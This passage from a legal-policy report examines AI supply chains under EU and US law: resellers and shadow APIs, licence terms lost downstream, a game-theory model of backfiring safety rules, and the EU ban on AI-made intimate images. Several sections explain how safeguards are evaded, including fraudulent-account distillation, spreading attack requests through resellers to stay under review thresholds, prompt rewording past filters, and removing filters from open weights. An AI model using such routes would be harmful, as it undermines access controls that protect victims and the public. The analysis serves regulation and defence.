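If C removes the emotion score, C is still responsible for the tool as its provider. Responsibility becomes difficult to assign again only if somebody changes the tool's purpose. Suppose C had sold the software for rehearsing speeches, and D used it to rank candidates by the clarity of their answers. D would then become the provider of a high-risk system, and C would have to help D comply, unless C had clearly specified that customers must not turn the software into a high-risk system.

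## Resale and hosting between developer and user

Resale can weaken a law even if nobody alters the model. Firm B, which resells access to A's model, may have one account with A and thousands of customers of its own. Those customers could include D, the employer, and E, who wants help with a cyberattack, and A might never learn that either exists.

### Six kinds of intermediary

The businesses between a developer and a user differ in what they can observe and what they can switch off. The last column of the table lists the rules that apply most directly to each one in the European Union.

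| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | Rules that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed cloud host | its customers' accounts and, if its contracts allow, their requests | a customer's access to any model it runs | mainly its contract with A |
| Firm that sells A's model under its own name | its users and their requests | its own service | a provider's duties, if it offers a system |
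| Router to many models | its customers and their requests | a customer's access through the router | mainly its contracts with developers |
| Unauthorised reseller | every request it forwards | a customer's access, though it earns nothing by doing so | A's terms, which it already breaks |
| Site that hosts open weights | downloads, but no later use | further downloads | rules on illegal online content |
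| App store | the app and its reviews, but no requests | new installations | rules on illegal online content |

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow API" for a service that sells access on its own credentials, does not document where it sends requests, and gets around a developer's regional restrictions. It excludes documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI cloud service and OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many developers' models and discloses its routes.

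A developer may know little even about the customers of a documented service. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways, the software that relays use to forward requests, and found that none tied each customer to a separate credential with the developer by default. A large relay could hardly do so, since Anthropic allows an organisation 100 workspaces and OpenRouter reports 10 million users. A relay can instead let customers supply their own keys from the developer, who can then link a request to the person who sent it.

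A site that hosts open weights can delete a file but not the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), and its public list showed ten takedown requests from governments and industry by November 2023. App stores, which the European Commission questioned in December 2026, have similarly limited control. A store can inspect an app and remove it, but it doesn't handle the conversations, which pass between the user's phone and the app maker's servers.

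### A new name on the same product

Suppose C drops the emotion score from its interview tool, which makes the tool lawful but still high-risk. If B then sells it as "B Interview" and changes nothing else, B becomes the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act because its name is on the product. The rule can apply to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A firm that pays C to build a tool and markets it under its own name is already a provider under the ordinary definition, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes.

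The rule gives candidates and inspectors a party they can find, even if they have never heard of C. But B may not understand how the tool works, and Brown warns that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the access or ability to deal with every risk. Article 25 allows B and C to divide the duties differently by contract, which makes sense if C has the documents and the engineers. It is less clear whether such a contract would protect B from a regulator or only settle which firm pays in the end. The European Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

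Article 25 does not apply if B only puts its name on A's ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot is not high-risk. The prohibitions in Article 5 may still apply to a reseller. If B supplies C's original tool, with the emotion score, to D for first use, B puts it into service and may violate point (f) alongside C and D.

### Terms that get lost on the way

A's terms normally bind only the customers who accepted them. If those terms forbid reading employees' emotions, the ban binds D only if B repeats it in its contract with C, and C repeats it in its contract with D. If B leaves it out, A can close B's account but probably has no claim against D. According to datalawgy's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider also cannot rely on terms that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing or examples promote those uses.

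For open weights, a licence takes the place of account terms. Some licences contain clauses against behaviour such as discrimination or disinformation. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that nearly all such clauses prohibit a particular use. They therefore amount to private use bans. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found one common family of these licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face.

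Software projects that use a model rarely keep these clauses in their own licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) linked models to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and checked in the code that each project loaded the model. In 35.5% of about 362,000 links, the project's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because the project had adopted a permissive licence and dropped the restrictions. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with a special machine-learning licence kept a licence of that kind.

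The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. Under two other sets of compatibility rules, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links have conflicts. Jewitt and his co-authors argue that conventional rules cover machine-learning licences poorly, and that such licences commonly require later software to include the original terms. Even on their definition, a conflict suggests that a person who installs the software may never see the prohibition, but it does not show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

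Carelessness probably explains much of the loss. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence and credit to the author. It found that only 5.75% of applications preserved a proper notice from the model they used, even though keeping it would have taken almost no effort. Restrictions also disappear on Hugging Face itself. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences there tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people derive new models from old ones.

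Losing these notices does not affect a statutory use ban. It matters more where a private clause was the only rule against a practice, as it might be for emotion scoring in Texas, because D may never learn of the clause.

### The user behind the reseller

A use ban binds D whether D buys from A, from B or from an anonymous seller on a messaging service. But an investigator who starts with a suspicious request on A's servers may struggle to find D, because A's records identify only B. B's records might identify D, or another reseller in a country that ignores European requests for information. Until the investigator knows where the user is, it may be unclear whether European law applies.

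The records may also be poor. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of them, only one provider had a valid corporate registration, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared. Most users were academics looking for cheaper or otherwise unavailable models, not people with something to hide, but such people could use the same services.

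European law gives deployers of high-risk systems some duties that would help investigators once those rules apply in December 2027. Article 26, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, requires D to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only if they are under D's control, so D has none to keep if B holds them. D must also report a serious incident first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. If D cannot reach the provider, the provider's incident-reporting rules apply to D.

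### Account checks that stop at the reseller

Resale weakens a capability limit more, because the limit may rely on A to decide who gets access, and A can no longer tell E from B's other customers. Article 55 and the American state laws bind the developer, and none of them expressly requires B to check its customers. Resale is still less damaging than publishing the weights, because an honest relay sends every request to A's servers, where A's refusals and filters keep working.

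Suppose A reviews any account in which more than 1% of requests concern breaking into networks. If E opens an account and sends 60 such requests out of 100, A will review it. If E sends the same 60 requests through B among 50,000 others, they make up only 0.12% of B's traffic and don't trigger a review. A could review B's account anyway and close it, but this would cut off B's honest customers while E moved to another reseller. Resale weakens A's control most when A has relaxed its safeguards for vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If one of those customers resold its access, E would avoid the vetting and face fewer safeguards.

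Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) suggests how large this trade can be. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that spread requests across its own API and other companies' clouds, and that replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant for training with those of unrelated customers.

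These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls it already supported. Its account of how it found the campaigns is still informative. It looked for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and similar prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times. E might need only a few dozen prompts, all different, so the same methods would probably miss E.

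Anthropic has responded partly with identity checks, which require an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification*. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* dates the checks on some new accounts to April 2026. The checks confirm who opened an account, but the owner can still sell access to others. Chinese "transfer stations" buy access abroad and redistribute it in China, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Companies from barred regions have also gained access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, as Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledges.

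A legislature could require resellers to check their customers and attach a stable label for each one to the requests they forward. A could then see that 60 suspicious requests came from one person without learning that person's name. The technical cost seems modest. Sun, Cai and colleagues propose similar labels for a different purpose, keeping customers' stored prompts apart, and estimate that one version would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%, excluding the cost of identity checks. Established routers and cloud hosts could comply, but would probably lose some customers to sellers who did not. The duty would achieve little against an unidentified seller abroad unless A or a payment company could cut that seller off.

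Customers of a relay also cannot be sure which model answers them, because a relay can read and change what passes through it. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model listings at three shadow APIs with a method that identifies models from their answers, and 11 listings failed. Two of the APIs sold GPT-5 but returned answers matching a small open model from China. In a trial with known models, the method was right 96% of the time, so its errors are unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

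*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models and more sellers. It compared answers from 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with answers obtained directly from the developers. Answers differed for at least one model at seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices and at two of the ten that did not. That gap could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. Altered instructions or settings can also change answers even when the model is the same. Four relays returned commands for software tools that the request had disabled, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

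A secret substitution may disappoint E, since a small model offers less help with an attack. It is worse for an honest deployer like D, which may have chosen A's model because of its published tests for bias. Those tests don't cover the model that is actually scoring the candidates.

### Handing the model to the downstream firm

Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, proposed requiring developers that sell a model for use in hiring, medicine, education or finance to hand over the weights, with documentation on the training and its data. The buyer could then test the model as often as it liked, remove parts of it or retrain it. Through an API, some tests are impossible and extensive testing is expensive. In return for this access, the buyer would bear full responsibility for the result. The law would also not need to define general-purpose AI.

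The proposal has merit for C's interview tool. If A's model misjudges certain accents, C could look for the fault and correct it instead of waiting for A. Regulators would have one firm to inspect. But full responsibility only works if C has the means to meet it. A startup with ten employees may miss a fault that A's larger team would have found, and may be unable to compensate everyone it harms.

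Dangerous abilities are a more serious problem. C wants a model that can assess interviews, but receives one that may also be able to attack a hospital's network. C will never use that ability, but a thief or a dishonest employee might, and A could neither observe nor stop it. Suppose A transfers the model to 1,000 firms, each with an independent 0.1% chance a year of losing the weights. The chance that at least one loses them within a year is about 63%. A single copy posted online would turn A's model into an open one, and making C fully responsible would not undo that.

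Engler conceded in November 2022 that transferring models would probably make misuse "mildly worse". He had deepfakes, harassment and disinformation in mind, and he thought no model-level intervention could prevent such misuse, so keeping the weights at A seemed to offer little protection. It offers more protection against cyberattacks in 2026, because A can filter requests and withdraw access as long as it holds the only copy.

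Most of the benefit is available without the full transfer. A could give C a smaller model that lacks hacking skills, which an interview tool hardly needs. Or C could test and alter the full model on a licensed cloud host's servers, with the host preventing the weights from leaving. The host would then have to guard the weights and watch for misuse, so it would no longer be fair to hold C solely responsible. The regulator would also have several firms to inspect again.

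## How a duty on one firm changes what the other does

C is the firm that fine-tunes A's model into an interview tool. If the law makes C responsible for the tool's safety, A may take less care over the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to work out when a rule would have this effect and when it would lead both firms to do more about safety.

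Asking which firm can avoid a harm at the lowest cost leaves out such reactions. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares a rule on C alone with a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He concludes that debates about which single party is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point". That goes too far, because a legislature still has to decide how much to require of each party, which depends on what each can do and at what cost.

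### The players and their profits

The game has a developer, such as A, and a specialist, such as C, which adapts the developer's model for one market. In the journal version of *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari define safety as investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as building filters or training a model to refuse. In the simplest version of the game, safety is the product's only attribute, and play goes as follows.

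1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue, or take the split as given.
3. The developer builds a model with a certain level of safety.
4. The specialist adds to that level or leaves it alone, but cannot lower it.
5. The product goes on sale and the firms share the revenue.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

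| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | safety of the model when it leaves the developer |
| β₁ | safety of the finished product |
| r | revenue for each unit of final safety |
| δ | the developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1 |
| c₀, c₁ | cost coefficients of the developer and the specialist |
| θ₀, θ₁ | legal minimums for β₀ and β₁ (θG and θD in the paper) |

The profits are:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

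Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each firm receives its share of the revenue and pays for its own work. A firm's cost rises with the square of the work it does, so doubling the work quadruples the cost. The specialist pays only for what it adds to the developer's model.

### The outcome without a law

Suppose that c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and that the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist, which moves last, would earn 0.5 in revenue from each further unit of safety. Its marginal cost is twice what it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25, however safe the developer has made the model. The developer knows this, faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. Final safety is therefore 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875, which is 0.25 in revenue less 0.0625 in costs.

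Both firms would earn more if each invested 0.5. Final safety would then be 1, and each would earn 0.25. But each firm pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half the resulting revenue, so each invests too little. A promise to invest 0.5 would not help, because once the developer had invested that much, the specialist could earn 0.3125 by investing only 0.25.

### A weak minimum on the specialist

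Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and binds only the specialist. The product already reaches 0.50 without the law. With it, the developer can invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49. The specialist accepts because this costs it 0.2401 and its share of the revenue is 0.245. Final safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.0049.

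Without the law, the developer would earn less by investing nothing. The specialist would still add only 0.25, so final safety and revenue would halve and the developer's profit would drop to 0.125. The minimum prevents this drop in profit by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Laufer and colleagues call the result *backfiring*, meaning that a safety rule leaves the product less safe than no rule would.

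In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety. The drop is largest just above 0.375, at almost a quarter. With a minimum below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A regulator that set the legal minimum slightly below current good practice, to spare weaker firms, could easily choose a number in the harmful range. The range shrinks if the developer has less to gain. With a 10% share of the revenue, it runs only from 0.475 to 0.50.

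The effect also depends on whether the minimum applies to the finished product or to the specialist's own contribution. In the game it applies to the finished product, so the specialist must make up for whatever the developer leaves out. If the law instead required the specialist to add at least 0.3 of safety to any model, the developer would still invest 0.25 and final safety would rise to 0.55. A duty to take particular steps, such as offering a human review, may therefore be less likely to backfire than a standard for the whole product.

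### Other minimums

Laufer and colleagues work out the case of 0.49 and a case with minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist. The other rows of the table use the same formulas and the same equal split of revenue.

| Legal minimum | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
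| 1, specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5, developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict minimum on the specialist alone makes the product much safer, so a rule that binds only the downstream firm can work in this example. However, the developer does just enough work to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. If the minimum were above 2, at least one firm would lose money, so nobody would make the product.

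In this game, a minimum on the developer alone cannot make the product less safe as long as the developer stays in the market, because the specialist adds 0.25 to the safety of any model. But the developer's profit falls, and the specialist gains from work it did not pay for.

With minimums of 0.5 and 1, both firms earn more than they would without a law. The law works as a commitment device because neither firm has to worry that the other will do less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation. Less flattering explanations, such as a wish to burden smaller competitors, are also possible, and the game provides no way to tell which is right.

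Setting minimums for both firms can still backfire if the minimums are too low. With minimums of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist, the developer cuts its investment to 0.1 and final safety falls to 0.45. In this example, a minimum of 0.25 for the developer, which is no more than it would invest anyway, is enough to prevent any backfiring.

### When the firms bargain over the split

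The paper's appendix assumes that the firms learn of the law and then choose the split that gives them the highest total profit. Without a law, they choose an equal split, and the results are the same as before. With a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist, the developer's share rises to 351/400, or almost 88%. The developer then invests 0.245 and earns 0.36995, and the specialist earns nothing. Final safety is 0.49, as with the fixed split.

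Bargaining therefore removes most of the waste but doesn't prevent the backfiring. The firms divide the work equally, which is the cheapest way to reach 0.49, and their total profit is 0.36995 instead of the 0.2499 they would earn with a fixed equal split. The bargaining rule maximises total profit regardless of who receives it. Here it leaves the specialist with no profit, and a real specialist would be unlikely to sign such a contract. Laufer and colleagues also report backfiring in simulations with other bargaining rules, including one that maximises the smaller of the two profits.

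For minimums of 0.5 and 1, the appendix uses an equal split, which gives each firm the 0.25 shown in the table. The total is 0.5 whenever the developer's share is between 25% and 75%, so maximising the total does not determine how much each firm gets. Both firms gain from the law only if the developer's share is between about 44% and 56%.

### The general theorems

Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring can occur beyond this example, in every one-attribute game with these squared costs, as long as both firms receive some of the revenue. In each such game, at least one minimum on the specialist, set below the safety level the product would reach anyway, makes the product less safe. They expect almost the same proof to work for costs that rise with higher powers of the investment.

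A matching theorem shows that, under the same conditions, both firms earn more if the law sets the developer's minimum a small amount ε above its unregulated level and the specialist's minimum 2ε above the product's unregulated level. In the example, ε = 0.1 gives minimums of 0.35 and 0.70, and each firm's profit rises to 0.2275.

In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues extend both theorems to a game in which the firms also invest in performance, written α. A firm's cost is then aα² + 2kαβ + bβ², where α and β are the amounts of performance and safety that it adds. The number k describes how the two kinds of work interact. If k is negative, doing both together is cheaper than doing them separately. If k is positive, safety work makes performance more expensive. Writing rα and rβ for the revenue from a unit of performance and a unit of safety, the backfiring theorem requires,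 for both firms:

k < √(ab), k < a·rβ/rα and k < b·rα/rβ

These conditions ensure that the firms would invest in both attributes without a law. If a, b, rα and rβ all equal 1, k has to be below 1. The theorem on mutual gains is stricter because it requires the absolute value of k to be below the same limits, so k can't be too negative either. If safety and performance help each other very strongly, the market may already reward safety so well that forcing both firms to do more doesn't increase their profits.

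The backfiring theorem, as printed in June 2025, sets the specialist's minimum just below the level of safety the *developer* would choose without a law. The intended level is probably that of the finished product, because in the example a minimum of 0.24, just below the developer's 0.25, changes nothing.

The theorems show that harmful and helpful minimums exist, but not how often a legislature would choose one. The journal version's simulations give some idea of this. In 49,686 games with different minimums and splits, minimums backfired only in a narrow set of cases, with modest effects on safety, while a wider set of minimums raised both firms' profits.

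### Bans and harms to outsiders

A ban differs from a minimum level of safety because C cannot comply by making its product safer. Under the European prohibition on reading employees' emotions, C has to remove its emotion score, whatever A does to the model. The game therefore gives no reason to think that such a ban would make A careless. It also doesn't cover a rule that blocks the release of a model with a dangerous ability.

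The game also assumes that buyers pay for safety. This is plausible when the buyer bears the harm, as when a hospital buys software that summarises doctors' notes and may be sued over mistakes. It is less plausible for C's interview tool, because D pays for the tool while the candidates suffer from its errors. The owner of a network that E attacks with A's model is not a customer. If buyers pay nothing for a kind of protection, and it does not make the product better or cheaper in some other way, profit-seeking firms won't provide any. A weak legal minimum then can't reduce protection, because there is none to reduce. But the law also can't raise the firms' profits, so they have more reason to resist it.

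The level of 1 in the example is only the level that suits the two firms best, because the formulas leave out damage to outsiders. A legislature that counted that damage might want a higher minimum.

Treating safety as one quantity also means that C can pay to replace any work A leaves undone. But Laufer himself writes in his essay that a company building medical software cannot easily find weaknesses it inherits from the base model. If C cannot repair A's faults, it may miss the legal minimum and never sell the product, and A would lose its share of the revenue. A would then have a reason to keep its model safe even if the law bound only C. The backfiring result is most convincing for work that either firm could do, such as adding filters or testing for offensive answers.

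The game also leaves out fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards, because the specialist can only add safety. In a footnote, Laufer and colleagues leave this case for further analysis.

### Revenue, contracts and competition

Both main results depend on shared revenue. If a developer gives away its weights and receives nothing from C's sales, δ is zero. In the game, such a developer invests nothing in safety with or without a law, so a weak minimum on C cannot reduce its effort. Real developers of open models may still care about safety because of their reputation or because they also sell hosted access. If C pays A a fixed price per request, A's income depends less directly on the safety of C's product than the formulas assume.

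The firms in the game cannot make a binding agreement on how much safety work each will do. If A and C could write an enforceable contract that required 0.5 from each, they would get the same gains as under the ideal law. The journal version notes that other contracts might serve the firms better than a simple revenue share. In practice, it may be hard to prove in court that A did less testing than it promised, and a regulator with the power to inspect A could still help in those cases.

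The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, but A may supply a thousand firms. Suppose A supplies C and a medical software company, and the example's formulas apply to each. Without a law, A invests 0.5, because its work now earns money in two markets, and both products reach 0.75. If the law sets a minimum of 0.74 for medical software alone, A earns most by cutting its investment to 0.25. The medical product falls only slightly, to 0.74, but C's tool falls to 0.50 even though no rule applies to it. Someone who studied only the regulated market would miss most of the damage.

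Competition between developers might prevent this, since C could switch to a rival with a safer model. Laufer and colleagues leave the effects of competition and of multiple specialists to future research.

### Testing the prediction

None of this is evidence about an existing law. The journal version states this and calls for observations that could challenge the theory. The numbers in the example have no units, so nobody can look up whether a real standard corresponds to 0.49 or 1.

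A test would have to compare how much safety work developers do before and after a law that binds only firms like C. Researchers have many laws to choose from, since *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. But A probably sells the same model in every state, so a rule in one state may change its work too little to detect. Researchers would also need A's safety budget or test results from before the law, and a duty on C alone gives A no reason to publish either.

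## One ban with different duties for provider and deployer

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to both suppliers and users of such systems, but a supplier can break it without wanting anyone to make such an image, while a user breaks it only on purpose. The people in the images are rarely the supplier's customers, so without a law the supplier has little commercial reason to protect them.

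### The Grok episode

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gained new picture-editing tools. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) that users then made of women and girls and shared on X. Regulators almost at once opened investigations under data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2026, 61 data protection authorities called for robust safeguards in a joint statement, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

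The Digital Services Act applies to AI-generated intimate images only once somebody shares them on a platform. EU law already restricted the distribution of intimate material, but no EU rule targeted the AI tools that make it, according to The Insider's *В ЕС хотят запретить генерацию интимных изображений реальных людей*. In March a European Parliament committee backed a ban that would exempt companies with mechanisms to block such content. Lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act, and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

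A ban on apps sold for undressing people would not have covered Grok, a general chatbot with many other uses. This is probably why the final law can also apply to providers whose products have an innocent purpose.

### The wording of the ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. This ban does not apply if the person explicitly consented to "that generation or manipulation", so agreeing to pose for a nude photograph does not permit an AI version. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, whether or not anyone consented. Its only exception is for conduct that national law permits, such as some police work.

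Both points forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A new paragraph, 1a, then narrows the ban for each party. A provider breaks it in two cases:

- such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

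A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

Recital 12 explains these duties. (A recital gives the reasons for an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but cannot override the articles.) Under this recital, the ban should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" of AI systems to make images, videos or audio. A, the developer, can therefore train an image model to draw human bodies accurately, even though that skill makes fake nudes more convincing. But A, like any other provider, must add safeguards to the system it supplies. The recital's suggestions include filters, trained refusals, abuse detection, a way to report problems, and cleaning the training data. Cleaning the data might reduce the model's ability, but a provider can choose other measures if they work well enough.

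The second case still resembles a capability limit in that it depends partly on what a system can do and makes release without adequate safeguards unlawful. But it covers only these kinds of output and does not prohibit the ability itself. It also gives the provider's safeguards a much firmer legal basis than the older prohibitions do, under which the Commission must infer a duty to have safeguards from a ban on supply.

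*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï, an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority, as saying the measure was "not a strict prohibition" because it concerned purpose and use rather than technology. Her description fits deployers well, but a provider can break the ban through weak safeguards alone, whatever the purpose of its product.

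The ban leaves out some images that victims may find just as humiliating. Soares mentions AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. They would probably be lawful under point (ba) if the lingerie covered her intimate parts, because the recital excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that do not reveal those parts. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, gives the example of AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs. Such images can seriously violate a woman's privacy without showing anything the law counts as intimate. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate, worries that victims will struggle to meet the requirement that the person be identifiable.

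### Six cases

The table applies the wording to six situations. In each, the provider is the party that supplied the system.

| Case | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people | breaks the ban | breaks it if acting professionally |
| A general image service with weak filters | breaks the ban if users can repeatedly obtain such material | breaks it only by seeking such material |
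| A deployer who gets round good filters | no breach at first, but must respond to the misuse | breaks the ban |
| Accidental output | breaks the ban only if the output was foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards were inadequate | no breach |
| A schoolchild acting privately | depends on the safeguards, as with any other user | probably outside the AI Act, though other laws may apply |
| An open-source release that a stranger alters | unclear | the stranger may count as a provider, a deployer or neither |

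A seller that advertises its undressing app as being for consenting adults only could argue that the app is outside the first case, since a system's intended purpose depends on such marketing. The app probably still falls within the second case if it has no reliable check for consent, because anyone can foresee that customers will upload pictures of other people. Under the recital, a system for realistic intimate images of identifiable people should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A box for the user to tick would hardly show that the woman in an uploaded photograph had agreed.

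Semenzin wants whoever creates or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove that they did not consent. The recital comes close to this for the design of such apps, but the new points in Article 5 do not expressly put the burden of proof on the user.

An inspector could test an image service with weak filters by using photographs of volunteers. If a plain request for a nude picture succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts, the result would be reproducible on any reasonable reading. The regulation sets no rate for reproducibility, however, and a success rate of one in 10,000 is harder to classify, though a million attempts would still produce about 100 images.

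It also describes the required safeguards in two ways. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, while under the recital it is enough that they "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider whose filter stops 99% of attempts might meet the second standard and fail the first. The recital also compares safeguards with the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough now may not be good enough for a system released in two years. A company that uses the same service to make birthday cards doesn't break the ban, even if the filters are weak.

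Testing is harder for child sexual abuse material, because a tester who produces it may commit a crime. Recital 13 mentions legitimate tests of a system's compliance among the permitted activities, but point (bb) leaves the defence to national law. In a country without a suitable defence, a provider might be prosecuted for checking its own safeguards.

Suppose an advertising agency, as deployer, finds a new way to reword blocked requests and uses it to make nude pictures of an actress. The agency has broken the ban, but the provider has not if its safeguards were adequate, which includes having anticipated tricks that were already well known. Once the provider learns of the new trick, it must take reasonable steps to stop it. The recital suggests that a provider which controls access, for example through a website, could also monitor for misuse within the limits of privacy law. Article 5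 sets no deadline for these corrections.

A travel company asks an AI system for a picture of its sales manager on a beach and receives one of her naked. The company did not want such a picture, so it has not broken the ban by generating it. Publishing the picture might break other laws, but paragraph 1a covers only the purpose for which a deployer uses the system. The provider could still be at fault if similar requests often had the same result, and these accidents might be evidence against it even though no user did anything wrong.

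A 14-year-old uses an app at home to make a nude picture of a classmate. The ban on use applies only to deployers, and the exemption for personal use probably means the child is not one, unless a court accepts the Commission's view that a crime is never purely personal. A young child may be below the age of criminal responsibility in any case.

Other laws may apply to the child. Seck and Maier point to a directive on violence against women that, from 2027, will require every member state to criminalise creating such images and then making them accessible to the public. That offence would not cover a picture that never left the child's phone. Laws on child sexual abuse material could still apply, since the classmate is probably a minor. But the classmate's best protection is probably the provider's duty, because it can stop the app from making the picture at all.

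### An open-source copy without its safeguards

Suppose A publishes an image generator with its code, weights and a filter, under an open-source licence. A stranger deletes the filter, trains the model further on nude photographs and posts the result. Article 5 has no exemption for open-source systems, so A may be liable for its original release.

A may not have supplied a *system*. If it published only the weights, it could argue that it released a model and that Article 5 does not cover models. But the new paragraph refers to a system's training and architecture, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to apply to some of those releases. A download that includes an interface and can immediately produce pictures looks like a system.

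The next question is whether the stranger made a "significant technical modification". If producing the banned images requires one, A's release falls outside the second case. The Act's list of definitions does not include the phrase. It does include "substantial modification", but that term depends on a check for high-risk systems, so it is little help with an ordinary image generator. Courts could interpret "significant technical modification" in at least three ways.

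| Test of significance | The stranger's cheap alteration | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| computation used | insignificant | A needs safeguards that survive cheap alterations |
| change in the system's behaviour | significant | A is not responsible, however easy the change was |
| effort and skill needed | depends on how hard the safeguards were to remove | A has a reason to make them harder to remove |

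The third interpretation seems best, because the recital concerns forms of circumvention that a provider can foresee. A provider can easily foresee someone deleting one line of code, but may not foresee an expert spending a month to remove the safeguards. This interpretation also resembles AlgorithmWatch's proposal during the drafting to excuse providers whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. But if the expert publishes a tool that removes the safeguards, the next person may need only five minutes. The regulation does not settle whether A's safeguards must be adequate only when A releases the system or also after such a tool appears.

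A's duty to correct misuse raises a similar problem. The recital requires only reasonable corrections, "taking into account" how the provider released the system, and A cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. One reading is that A therefore has a lighter duty than a firm that hosts its system. Another is that A should have added stronger safeguards before release, because it knew it would be unable to correct mistakes later. The second reading is more convincing, since otherwise a firm could reduce its duties by choosing the form of release that is hardest to control. But this reading could discourage people from publishing image models at all, because nobody may know how to make the safeguards durable enough.

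If the stranger supplies the altered system commercially and designed it to make banned images, he falls within the first case and cannot rely on anyone else's safeguards. A hobbyist who uses it only at home may be neither a provider nor a deployer. The final text covers a deployer who removes safeguards and then misuses the system, as AlgorithmWatch wanted, but doesn't make the removal a separate offence.

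### Guidelines, app stores and enforcement

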